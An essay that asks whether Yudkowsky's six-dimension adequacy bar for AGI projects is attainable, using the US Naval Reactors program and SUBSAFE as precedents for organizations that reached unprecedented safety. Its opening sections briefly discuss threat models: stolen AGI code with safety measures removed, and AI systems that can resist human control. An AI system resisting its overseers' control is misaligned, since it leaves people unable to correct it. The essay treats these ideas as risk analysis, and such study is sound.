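# Organizations that reached reliability no predecessor had, as precedents for AI developers

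## What is the adequacy bar for AI developers, and why would anyone call it unattainable?

A high-reliability organization is one that runs a hazardous technology for a long time with far fewer disasters than its opportunities for disaster would suggest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organizations in the mid-1980s. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues started with three: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

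Some writers hold that no AI company now meets the standards of command, secrecy and technical caution needed to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or outdoes people across most intellectual work. One can object that no institution has ever met such standards, so requiring them amounts to telling companies to give up. Nuclear navies and airlines are relevant to this objection because they reached standards that nobody had reached before.

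### Six dimensions and their grades

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is the fullest statement of the standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. MIRI staff published it, lightly edited, in May 2022. A project is operationally adequate if it has enough of all six qualities, and the adequacy bar is the minimum that counts as enough.

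- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control of the project, up to the last board member, understand how hard and dangerous the work is. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, adds that non-technical leaders must be unable to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project.
- Research closure: the project can keep its discoveries inside a trusted group. At the adequate level everyone on the staff agrees with this, and people learn only what their own work requires.
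- Strong operational security: outsiders cannot steal the code. A token effort keeps strangers from wandering through the building. An adequate one means that a major government could not take the code unnoticed without going well beyond its routine methods.
- Common good commitment: leaders and staff care about people alive today and about the far future, and have enough moral humility to hold back from acting on every idea that seems good to them.
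- Alignment mindset: alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Someone with technical control must be able to foresee failures that nobody has yet observed and invent deep protections against them, and everyone else must expect the job to be terribly hard.
- Requisite resources: the project has the computing power, talent and private insights to stay well ahead of less cautious rivals.

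The researcher had asked for minimal, adequate and good performance on each dimension. Yudkowsky replied that he tends to sort projects simply into adequate and not adequate, but he supplied finer grades all the same: token, improving, adequate and, for some dimensions, excellent. Token and improving are both failing grades. Resources is the only dimension with a fifth grade, unrealistic, and so the only one with the whole scale:

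- Token: the project has enough money, researchers and computing power to attract more of each.
- Improving: it matches, say, Facebook's AI laboratory of 2017, and can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the rest of the field.
- Adequate: it can get things done two years before anyone else, and rivals could not obviously catch up even if they tried.
- Excellent: there is one major project that good researchers know to join, adequate on every other dimension, and its main competitors lack equal money or equal talent.
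- Unrealistic: a single worldwide Manhattan Project has vastly more computing power and skilled labor than anyone else, and can take ten extra years to get alignment right.

Adequate is in the middle of this scale, well short of perfection. Yudkowsky warns developers against pursuing some of the higher grades. He tells readers not to try to create the worldwide project, because the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor. He also finds it hard to see how anyone could pursue excellent security, meaning military grade, without doing more harm than good.

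The bar is still hard to clear, because a project must meet it on all six dimensions at once and strength in one place doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a tightly closed project merges with a looser one, Yudkowsky gives the merged project the looser one's grade for closure. At most one project in the world can be adequate on resources at any time, since adequacy there requires being two years ahead of everyone else.

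He set the bar so high because, in the scenario he thought most likely, a project would spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet safely use for the one task that mattered, stopping anyone else from building a destructive one. During that time, anyone who had the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world, so a single theft would be enough. Even leaked ideas would be deadly, because he estimated that a careless team could use them to build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labor.

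People who reject the forecast will want a lower bar. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expect AI systems to go through a long stage in which they can resist human control in some circumstances but not in others. They point out that cars and planes became safer because people found and fixed problems as they appeared, and AI developers could do the same during this stage. If they are right, AI developers may not need to be adequate in Yudkowsky's sense before they start.

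### The counsel of despair

Even if the forecast is roughly right, a practical reader will object that the bar condemns AI development while seeming to offer conditions it could meet. An executive at an AI company who sincerely wants to comply learns that her company fails, that every rival fails, and that no institution in history has passed, which gives her nothing to act on. If she works for a year and raises her company from "token" to "improving", it fails again. Her critic never has to withdraw the verdict, because he can always find one of the six dimensions on which her company falls short.

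Yudkowsky gave part of this complaint to a character in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in the same month as the six dimensions. The character, Amber, has invested in a company that plans to send trading drones to poor countries. Coral, a computer security expert, explains that the drones will be safe from fraud only if the company has someone at cofounder level with a rare talent for finding a design's hidden assumptions. Amber protests that this is "an unreasonably difficult requirement" and asks what to do instead, but Coral does not know.

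Coral also has a mathematical reason for giving so little credit to small improvements. If the odds against a badly led project are a million to one, patient advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. The chance of success follows a logistic curve as effort increases, flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. In 2017 Yudkowsky placed both OpenAI and DeepMind in the "basement" of that curve for alignment mindset.

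The arithmetic is sound, but it strengthens the executive's complaint. A critic who already believes a project is in the basement will see no value in any step it takes, and the executive has no obvious way to prove that it was never there.

Her complaint combines two claims that need separate answers. The first is that the bar is unattainable, meaning no developer could meet it. The second is that it is untestable, meaning no evidence could establish that a developer had met it.

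Yudkowsky and his colleagues do not themselves call the bar unattainable. In the fundraising post that first listed the criteria publicly, MIRI (2017) said that no existing project met them all but that it saw various ways for projects to do so. Five years later, in a comment under Yudkowsky's text, Bensinger still thought no project was anywhere near adequate, but called the criteria "really basic stuff". In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes of alignment itself, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

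These writers predict that developers will not meet the bar in time, and their advice has changed accordingly. MIRI's *The Problem*, a later statement of its position, treats human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. An institution that once did something unprecedented is evidence against the claim that developers cannot meet the bar, but it is much weaker evidence against the prediction that they will not, since most institutions never do anything of the kind.

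The charge that the bar is untestable has firmer support in Yudkowsky's own text, at least for one dimension, alignment mindset. An inspector can check whether a server room has guards and no outside network connection, but alignment mindset is harder to check. Yudkowsky concedes that there are no clear instructions for acquiring it that don't depend on particular people, and in 2017 he thought that a project that wanted it would essentially have to trust him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. He also thinks that people who lack the skill have trouble recognizing it in others, an idea he takes from the investor Paul Graham, who observed that chief executives without taste in design cannot tell which designers have it. If so, only people who already have alignment mindset can certify that a project has it, and outsiders have to take their word for it.

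Barnett and colleagues make a related criticism when they call Yudkowsky and Soares's views unfalsifiable, though they have a stake in the matter, since their own critics tell them that their company's work will destroy the world. They are criticizing the theory that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Applying the same criticism to the adequacy bar would require further argument, because a list of requirements for a company could be easy to check even if a theory about future machines were impossible to test.

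### The precedent argument

History offers a reply to the claim that the bar is unattainable. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, came close to stating it in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022). Raemon had found a report of hospital reforms followed by a fall to zero in serious harm to patients, and, though wary of the figure, took encouragement from the thought that "we have working examples of industries becoming safer on purpose". Spelled out, the precedent argument runs as follows:

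1. Some institutions have reached safety records that no earlier institution had reached.
2. Before they did so, an observer could have said, truly, that nobody had ever met such a standard.
3. Therefore the fact that nobody has met a standard does not prove that nobody can.
4. Those institutions reached their records by changing how they worked. Luck or a milder hazard does not explain the results.
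5. AI developers could make changes of the same kind, to similar effect.
6. Therefore the adequacy bar may be attainable, although no AI developer has met it.

A single true case is enough to support steps 1 to 3, so they are hard to dispute, but they establish very little. A perpetual motion machine would also be unprecedented, and the success of the airlines does not make one any likelier. The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the other. Raemon, for instance, doubted that lessons from carriers and power plants would transfer to research, because their crews repeat similar tasks and find out quickly when they make a mistake. Raemon also judged Yudkowsky's bar to be the higher one, closer to a description of an AI company that a researcher could feel good about joining.

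The main candidates for such a precedent are the US Naval Reactors program, which has run reactors for about seventy years without a reactor accident; SUBSAFE, the Navy program that ended a long run of submarine losses; and commercial aviation, which is now about forty times safer than it once was. A case supports the argument only if it has a record that no predecessor matched, a hazard that could have caused disaster many times over, and a change in practice that historians can trace.

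The record must also be one of safety, which is different from reliability. Nancy Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complain that scholars of high-reliability organizations and their opponents have failed to separate the two. A valve that sticks shut is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt if shut is the harmless position. A missile that always launches on command is reliable, but launching it is safe only if the command is right.

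The hazard must have had many chances to do harm, because a clean record over a few trials means little. An organization that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster each time it operates will still have a clean record after a hundred operations about 90% of the time. After ten thousand, the chance of a clean record is about one in 22,000. By the same logic, an organization passed an early test in the Berkeley research if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Near misses, events that could have caused a disaster but did not, help show that the danger was real. They are also warnings, and an organization is wrong to treat them as proof that its defenses work.

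The demand for a traceable change is the hardest to satisfy. Roberts admits that most research in her field starts with organizations that researchers already believe are reliable. This method can identify habits that successful organizations share, but it cannot show whether failed ones had the same habits. The original Berkeley team also knew little about how its three organizations had worked in the past, although each had taken many years to become so reliable. Roberts uses a story she calls apocryphal to illustrate the danger of copying practices without knowing their history. On the eve of the Second World War, an officer noticed that whenever a certain gun fired, one crew member stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could tell him why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer there.

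A historian looking for the cause of a safety record therefore needs a date on which people began to do something differently. Often the most important change is in who has the power to refuse. A technical authority is an office, independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, that owns the safety requirements. It alone can grant a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement. A manager who wants to skip a requirement must then ask for permission, and somebody must sign for it. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral fears the reverse arrangement, in which a security adviser with little standing has to win an argument every time she wants to keep a protection. Yudkowsky's remedy for AI projects is a technical lead with effectively unlimited political capital. A technical authority gives some of that power to an office, so that it can outlast the person who first held it.

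## How has Naval Reactors run reactors for seventy years without a reactor accident?

Hyman Rickover founded the office that controls every reactor in the US Navy. He ran it for more than 33 years, and throughout that time he personally held the power to refuse. The office, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program but usually called Naval Reactors, has by its own count never had a reactor accident. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2025), its current director told a Senate subcommittee that naval nuclear propulsion was still an "incredible but unforgiving technology".

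### A reactor in a tank of water

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, a captain in its ship-design bureau, and several colleagues to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. The laboratory there belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of developing atomic energy. Physicists understood the theory of nuclear power, but nobody had the materials or components for a reactor that would fit in a submarine. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) dates its beginning to August 4, 1948, when the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch with Rickover as its head. He also held a post at the Commission, so he ran both agencies' parts of the work.

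Rickover had his contractors build the first reactor on land. Between 1950 and 1953, Westinghouse built a full-scale submarine power plant, later called S1W, at a government test station in Idaho. The plant was inside a submarine hull, surrounded by a tank holding 300,000 gallons of water to represent the sea. The operators started the chain reaction on March 30, 1953. They reached full power on June 25 and held it for 96 hours, long enough to simulate crossing the Atlantic underwater. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, put to sea almost 19 months later, on January 17, 1955.

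The program moved fast. In August 1949 the Navy's top officer set January 1955 as the date for a submarine reactor to be ready for sea, and Rickover met it to the month. He did this by letting the shipyard start on Nautilus in August 1951, a year and a half before anyone knew whether the prototype would run. He was cautious about the order of the tests, though, and required a full-scale reactor to work on land before a crew depended on one underwater.

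Operators ran the prototype, S1W, until 1989, long after Nautilus sailed, and more than 13,000 officers and sailors trained on it. The program still has a prototype plant in New York State, where engineers can test new designs before putting them in the fleet.

Rickover also gave up a type of reactor that worked. The second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, used liquid sodium to carry heat from the reactor, while Nautilus used pressurized water. Seawolf's plant ran satisfactorily for almost two years, but experience led the Navy to prefer water, and in December 1958 it replaced the plant with one like that of Nautilus. Every later American nuclear warship has used pressurized water, so nearly all the program's experience comes from one kind of reactor.

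### One office and one director

Naval Reactors is responsible for its reactors from research and design through construction, operation and repair to disposal, so its engineers cannot pass a flaw on to another organization. Rickover applied the same principle to individuals when he said of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." A team that NASA sent to look for practices that might make human spaceflight safer reported that Naval Reactors engineers must treat each recommendation as something they will own for the rest of their careers (NASA, 2003).

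Rickover retired in 1982, and an arrangement built around one man could have ended with him. On February 1 of that year President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, for the stated purpose of "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until changed by law. The full text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, gives the director unusual powers:

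- One person heads both the Navy's half of the program and the Energy Department's half.
- The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but may be a civilian.
- The director both prescribes and enforces the safety standards for naval reactors.
- The director has a say in choosing the people who supervise, operate and maintain the reactors.
- The director reports to the head of the Navy and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy.

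Congress moved the provision to a different part of the law in December 2025, but the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order intact.

The director's term is eight years, which the NASA team called the longest chartered tenure in the military. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle that year, describes this as a minimum, but the order allows the two Secretaries to shorten or extend the term if they agree. Admiral John Richardson served from 2012 to 2015. Even so, the program has had eight directors since 1948. A director with eight years ahead of him will probably have to face an awkward problem himself rather than leave it to his successor, as an officer on a two-year posting can.

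The order also partly provides what Yudkowsky and Bensinger call trustworthy command. The law requires the person in charge to understand the technology. Two politicians who need no nuclear training can still remove that person, but only if both agree.

Naval Reactors is an imperfect example of a technical authority, however. The Columbia board praised it for separating technical decisions from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. In NASA's account, the separation is less complete. Naval Reactors is independent of the managers who buy the Navy's ships, but it has its own project managers, who report to the same director as its engineers. Its reactor safety section is one of 25 sections and has no special veto. If its head cannot settle a disagreement with another section, they take it to the admiral.

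The program's leaders don't want a separate safety department because they want every engineer to feel responsible for safety, and they worry that such a department would let the others relax. This makes the program depend heavily on its director, who has to weigh a delay against a risk with nobody above him whose only job is safety.

### Margins

Some of the safety comes from physics. In a pressurized-water reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel and also keeps the chain reaction going by slowing down neutrons. If the reactor starts to overheat, the water expands and slows fewer neutrons, so the reaction weakens by itself and the crew doesn't have to act at once. The metal fuel elements hold in the radioactive products of fission, and a separate loop of water drives the turbines, so the water that touches the fuel never reaches the turbines.

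Engineers then add margin because they assume things will go wrong. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director when NASA visited, had a corollary to Murphy's law: "Expect the worst to happen." Designers duplicate vital pumps and valves and give operators time to respond and back each other up. Separate groups carry out several different safety analyses of each plant. They consider many ways a reactor could produce too much power or lose cooling, and work out how each would affect the plant, people and the environment.

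Naval designers apply the same thinking to alarms, allowing only those that require a response from the operator. Crews do not routinely run a plant with an alarm uncorrected. By contrast, at Three Mile Island, the civilian plant in Pennsylvania that had a serious accident in 1979, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident, and another 100 went off when it began.

Designers also avoid changing anything that works unless they can show a clear benefit. Some of this conservatism came from the Navy's military needs. A warship's reactor must survive battle shock and rapid changes of power with the crew living a short walk away, so the Navy had reason to pay for strength that a power company might have considered excessive.

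### Choosing and training people

At least two senior engineers interview every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and then the director interviews the applicant and makes the final decision. Houston told the Senate that he had interviewed hundreds of candidates in his first year. For engineering jobs at headquarters, three senior staff interview each candidate before the director does. Everyone in the management hierarchy, including the head of public communications, has training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

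Rickover wanted operators to know both what to do and why a procedure worked. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks on theory, including thermodynamics and reactor principles. They then spend another 24 weeks at a working reactor, on land or on a moored training ship, where each must qualify as an operator before going to sea. They must qualify again when they reach their ship. After that, most operators must requalify every two years, and operators on most ships take written exams at least monthly. By the end of 2024 the program had trained more than 158,000 operators.

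An outside board examines each ship's crew every year. Its members set written exams, interview sailors, read the engineering records and watch the crew handle simulated emergencies. They report to the captain's superiors and, in parallel, to Naval Reactors.

### Decisions on paper

NASA's team found that Naval Reactors makes technical decisions by letter. Staff can discuss a problem by telephone if they write down what they agreed, but nobody may authorize an action by email. A proposal from one of the program's two design laboratories goes through these steps:

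1. Engineers at the laboratory write a recommendation without asking headquarters in advance what it would accept. Specialists at the laboratory review it. The authors must include any dissenting opinion and explain why they did not follow it.
2. The responsible engineer at headquarters asks other specialists for comments and writes a reply.
3. That engineer circulates the reply to everyone who must agree to it. A specialist left off the list can ask to join it. The director gets a pink copy and can put the letter on hold.
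4. Each reviewer considers whether the action is sound in his or her own discipline and whether it is suitable overall.
5. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears both sides.
6. If the reply changes substantially along the way, its author must go back to the people who had already agreed to it.

The laboratory is expected to object again if it thinks headquarters got the answer wrong. The companies that ran the laboratories in 2003 received a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they would not lose money by raising a problem late.

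All this writing takes time, but Rickover valued the effort it required. "Nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments," he said, because a weakness that goes unnoticed in conversation becomes obvious on the page. The letters also tell later engineers why their predecessors chose a requirement. Knowing the reason can help them avoid following a requirement that no longer serves a purpose, as the gun crew in Roberts's story did when they kept holding horses that were no longer there.

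Naval Reactors makes managers responsible for criticizing a proposal themselves when everyone seems to agree, because a procedure for recording dissent is of little use if nobody dissents. Bowman said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he had heard no differing opinions. Since 1996 the program has also given its staff a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which covers the engineering failure and why managers need to seek out minority views. More than 5,000 people had taken it by 2003.

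### Several routes for bad news

The director hears about problems directly from people throughout the program rather than relying on his deputies. In 2003 about 40 people from headquarters, field offices and contractors reported directly to him. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors spoke to him privately at least every two weeks and wrote to him every two weeks. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every quarter, or every month while their ships were under repair. To hide a problem from him, a manager would have needed several other people to leave it out of their letters.

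Naval Reactors also keeps inspectors in field offices at shipyards and training reactors. They make unannounced visits on all three shifts and can stop an unsafe operation. Sites must assess their own weaknesses before an inspection from headquarters, and the headquarters inspectors mark a site down if its assessment missed something. This gives site managers a reason to report a fault before the inspectors find it.

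The program's staff sort problems into a pyramid, with minor deficiencies at the bottom, then near misses, then incidents, and a reactor accident at the top. The ship's captain or the head of the facility must report every incident to the director. Future captains hear one lecture about megacuries of radioactivity and then another about picocuries, a unit a billion billion times smaller. The lectures are meant to teach them that a crew that worries about picocuries will never have to deal with megacuries.

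In 1991 auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports from the program's nine land-based prototype reactors. According to NASA's team, the auditors found reports of blown fuses, loose wires, and trainees' mistakes in procedures, which most organizations would not have written down.

### What zero accidents can prove

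Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover told a House subcommittee that there had been no accident involving a naval reactor in 26 years and more than 1,800 reactor-years (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. By July 2003 the program had passed 5,400 reactor-years and its ships had traveled more than 128 million miles. Naval Reactors (2021) reported 7,100 reactor-years and 166 million miles. By December 2024 the totals had reached 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles, still without an accident. The mileage has since passed 179 million (Houston, *Access anywhere, anytime*, 2026). With 97 reactors in service at the end of 2024, the program should reach roughly 7,800 reactor-years by the end of 2026.

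A clean record limits how high the accident rate is likely to be. Suppose accidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in 7,600 reactor-years is then *e* raised to the power −7,600*r*, which falls to 5% when 7,600*r* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore 3/7,600, or about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years.

| If the true rate were one accident per | Chance of none in 7,600 reactor-years |
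|---|---|
| 1,000 reactor-years | 0.05% |
| 2,500 reactor-years | 5% |
| 10,000 reactor-years | 47% |
| 100,000 reactor-years | 93% |

So the record all but rules out a rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one ten times lower. At the upper bound of one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the Navy would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take its present fleet another 230 years.

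The calculation also makes the program look safer than it should, for three reasons. First, it counts each reactor-year as a year of running. The total grew by about 100 a year between 2003 and 2024, when the Navy had roughly 100 reactors, so a reactor seems to be credited with a full year even if its ship spends months in a dockyard. If reactors were at power only half the time, the bound per year at power would be twice as high. Second, it treats each reactor-year as a separate trial, but many ships share a design, and one hidden flaw could affect dozens of them at once. Third, the selection problem that Roberts admits in her own field applies here too. If Naval Reactors had had an accident in 1970, anyone looking for a precedent would have chosen a different organization.

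Event reports are probably the best evidence about the risk of rarer accidents, which can't be judged from the count of zero. A serious accident usually requires several failures at once, so a program close to disaster should see some of those failures happen separately. Reports of only minor faults, such as blown fuses, are therefore more reassuring than another thousand reactor-years without an accident would be. But the GAO's sample came from prototypes on land, and outsiders cannot read the equivalent reports for the ships.

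### What the count leaves out

The program doesn't define "reactor accident" where it makes this claim. The best clue is in the NASA study, which puts a reactor accident at the top of the pyramid and compares it to the loss of a space shuttle. That suggests the term means severe damage to a reactor, such as melted fuel. Leaks, spills, contaminated skin, unplanned shutdowns and operators' mistakes all rank lower, so any number of them could occur and the program would still count zero reactor accidents.

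The program's second claim, that no release of radioactivity has had an adverse effect on health or the environment, also allows for releases that do no harm. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the fleet and its bases do release some radioactivity. The long-lived gamma radioactivity released within 12 miles of shore has totaled less than 0.002 curie each year since 1971, which is less than the amount naturally present in a submarine's volume of harbor water.

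The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines: USS Thresher in 1963, which led it to create SUBSAFE, and USS Scorpion in 1968. Neither loss counts as a reactor accident, because the Navy treats flooding and reactor failure as separate hazards and makes different offices responsible for them. Mueller and colleagues add that the sunken reactors should not release their fission products, because seawater cools the fuel and the cladding corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year. The distinction is reasonable for judging reactors, but it matters less to a crew, who can die in a submarine whose reactor is working properly. A reactor could also shut down exactly as designed and leave a submarine without propulsion when it needed to surface, and this would not count as a reactor accident.

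Nearly all these figures come from the program itself. The director sets the safety standards, enforces them and runs the organization that has to meet them. Mueller and colleagues work for the program, and Houston approved their report. The NASA study is also less independent than it looks, because the program's head of reactor safety signed to confirm that its description was accurate, and the team based it mainly on a handful of meetings. It is good evidence of what the rules require, but weaker evidence of how closely people follow them. The program also keeps most of its technical requirements secret. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025) notes that the program issued no general annual report from 2021 to 2024.

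Outsiders sometimes review the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, reviews the secret safety analyses for each new naval design, and the Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbors that nuclear ships use. The most thorough public review was a 14-month GAO investigation in the early 1990s. Members of Congress had asked GAO to examine reactor safety and oversight, and whether secrecy could be hiding problems. According to NASA's team, the auditors had unrestricted access to people, facilities and records. GAO found no evidence of unsafe radiological conditions and no worker who had exceeded the annual exposure limit, though the program approved $68 million to deal with asbestos. The investigation covered laboratories and land prototypes, not ships at sea.

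The claim of no reactor accidents is still probably true. A melted core would be very hard to hide for decades. The fleet visits more than 150 ports, and tens of thousands of sailors have served in it, many of whom later worked at civilian nuclear plants. Smaller failures are much easier to hide, so the public has to trust the program about those or wait for someone to come forward.

GAO (1980) investigated 17 allegations by two former instructors at the training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut. The instructors described valves that leaked radioactive water and steam, exposure to asbestos dust, and frequent malfunctions that forced unplanned shutdowns. In 2014 the Navy disclosed that enlisted sailors on the training staff in Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on a qualification exam. No reactor accident followed, as one would hope with so many other safeguards. But Naval Reactors relies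 on exams to check whether operators understand their plants, and sailors who copy the answers can pass without that understanding.

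## How did SUBSAFE end a long run of submarine losses?

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher was making a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. The crew of a rescue ship on the surface heard a broken message reporting "minor difficulties" and an attempt to blow, or force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air so that the submarine would rise. But Thresher sank until the pressure crushed its hull, killing all 129 people aboard. *USS Thresher* (2023), from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), calls it the deadliest submarine accident in American history. The Navy started its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, in June 1963. NAVSEA, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, now runs the program.

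### From a pipe joint to the seabed

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. Brazing joins pieces of metal with a melted alloy and, unlike welding, does not melt the pieces themselves. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of the joints, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the ship. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the Navy's testimony to Congress about SUBSAFE, reports that 14 percent were substandard. The Navy still let Thresher sail. If the same rate held for all 3,000 joints, more than 400 were substandard. Sampling error alone puts the number anywhere between about 270 and 610, and the tested joints may not have been typical, because inspectors chose them to suit a schedule.

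The Navy believes that at least one joint failed during the dive and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Submarines normally use propulsion to rise from depth, so the crew had to rely on compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks. Moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes, and the tanks emptied too slowly to offset the weight of the water coming in.

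This explanation is not certain. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, reports that acoustic experts dispute it because a leak at that depth would have been extremely loud, and recordings of the sinking contain no such sound. If they are right, something other than flooding shut down the reactor, but the crew would still have had no propulsion and a ballast system that did not work at depth.

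The investigators also looked for the causes of the faults and found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. They also found that records of the work on Thresher and its critical materials were incomplete or missing (Leveson, *Engineering a Safer World*, 2011), so engineers often could not look up whether a particular joint was sound.

### Two goals and a boundary

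The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking and issued its requirements that December. The program's only goals are to keep the sea out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope makes strict rules practical, because the Navy applies the most demanding ones only to the parts that keep a submarine watertight or bring it back to the surface.

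Engineers mark those parts on drawings, and the line around them is the SUBSAFE certification boundary. Inside it are the pressure hull, the pipes and valves that hold seawater, and the systems that the crew would use to recover from flooding. For everything inside the boundary, the Navy certifies four things:

- Design: the drawings and specifications meet the safety requirements.
- Material: the correct metal or component is in the correct place.
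- Fabrication: qualified people put it together by an approved process.
- Testing: the parts, the systems and finally the whole submarine perform as the designers intended.

The Navy certifies a submarine only on objective quality evidence, which means signed records of materials, work and tests that someone else can verify. Sullivan testified that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without this evidence, even if skilled workers did the work well. Leveson adds that the program does not use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of its causes, because usually nobody can verify the estimates.

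Certification can lapse, so the Navy controls all later work inside the boundary. Under the re-entry control procedure, a worker needs written authorization to open a certified system. The system regains its certification only after the people who did and checked the work have signed for it. Crews and shipyards must inspect critical parts for wear and corrosion on a fixed schedule. If they miss an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive.

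### One weld, from purchase to certificate

When a shipyard welds a new steel plate into a submarine's pressure hull during a long overhaul, the Navy's manuals and forms require roughly these steps.

1. The shipyard buys the plate under a contract that includes the SUBSAFE requirements. The plate comes with records that trace it back through smelting to the source of the metal. Inspectors check its markings when it arrives and may test its composition.
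2. Before anyone welds, the shipyard must have a tested procedure for this type of weld. Under NAVSEA's welding standard, a responsible official certifies that the procedure passed. The shipyard also keeps a qualification record for each welder, with a name, a badge number and the date of the test.
3. The hull is inside the boundary, so planners open a re-entry control record. It identifies the job and the standards the work must meet, and the person who authorizes it signs.
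4. The welder fills in a weld history sheet like the one in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *COMUSFLTFORCOMINST 4790.3 REV C CH-7*, the fleet's maintenance manual. The welder enters the traceable number of the filler metal, and the sheet also gives the minimum temperature to which the steel must be heated beforehand.
5. Inspectors test the weld. For some joints they look for cracks with magnetic particles as the weld builds up, layer by layer. Anyone holding the inspection record must be able to find the joint, and anyone looking at the joint must be able to find the record.
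6. The weld supervisor signs the sheet, and so does someone from SUBSAFE quality assurance.
7. A person who did not do the work checks that the paperwork is complete, and the shipyard closes the re-entry record.
8. Auditors from headquarters sample the overhaul's records and inspect some of the installed equipment. They may or may not pick this weld.
9. The manager in charge of the submarine presents the whole package to a senior official, who certifies the submarine for sea trials. After the trials, officials review it again before allowing unrestricted operations.

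Under SUBSAFE, even a perfect weld can fail certification if the welder forgets to write down the filler number. The shipyard must then find the missing evidence, redo the work or ask for a waiver. These records matter because Thresher's investigators could not tell good joints from bad ones without them.

### Who can say no

Three offices share control of a submarine's certification. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and delivery. The technical authority owns the requirements, and the managers may choose only from designs it has approved. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and checks whether the other two follow the rules. Only the technical authority can grant a waiver, although NASA (2002) found that it had delegated some minor decisions to shipyards, within written limits.

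All three offices attend the program manager's presentation of the package, and any of them can stop the certification until somebody resolves the problem. SUBSAFE therefore separates powers more completely than Naval Reactors, where one director rules on both safety and schedule. The separation is still incomplete at the top, because the executive in charge of submarine programs signs the certificate for a new submarine and also has submarines to deliver. The other two offices protect safety by withholding their agreement, and Leveson thinks this works only because top management backs them when program managers complain.

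The Navy conducts two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines one submarine and the evidence for the work done on it. Its most thorough part is the "vertical" audit, in which the auditors pick a few critical components and check all the evidence for each. A functional audit examines an organization, such as a shipyard, a design supplier or NAVSEA's own headquarters, to see whether its procedures can produce work that deserves certification. The Navy repeats these audits every two years. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE sites, so the auditors know the work and can take ideas back to their own sites.

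Auditors see only a sample, so the program also depends on workers to report mistakes. When NASA's team visited Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, managers were holding about 140 formal reviews a year of non-nuclear problems. The agreement with the local union prevented managers from using the results to punish a worker, but they could punish someone who had hidden a mistake. Reports of significant problems had to reach the other naval shipyards within 24 hours.

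### Sixteen losses, then one

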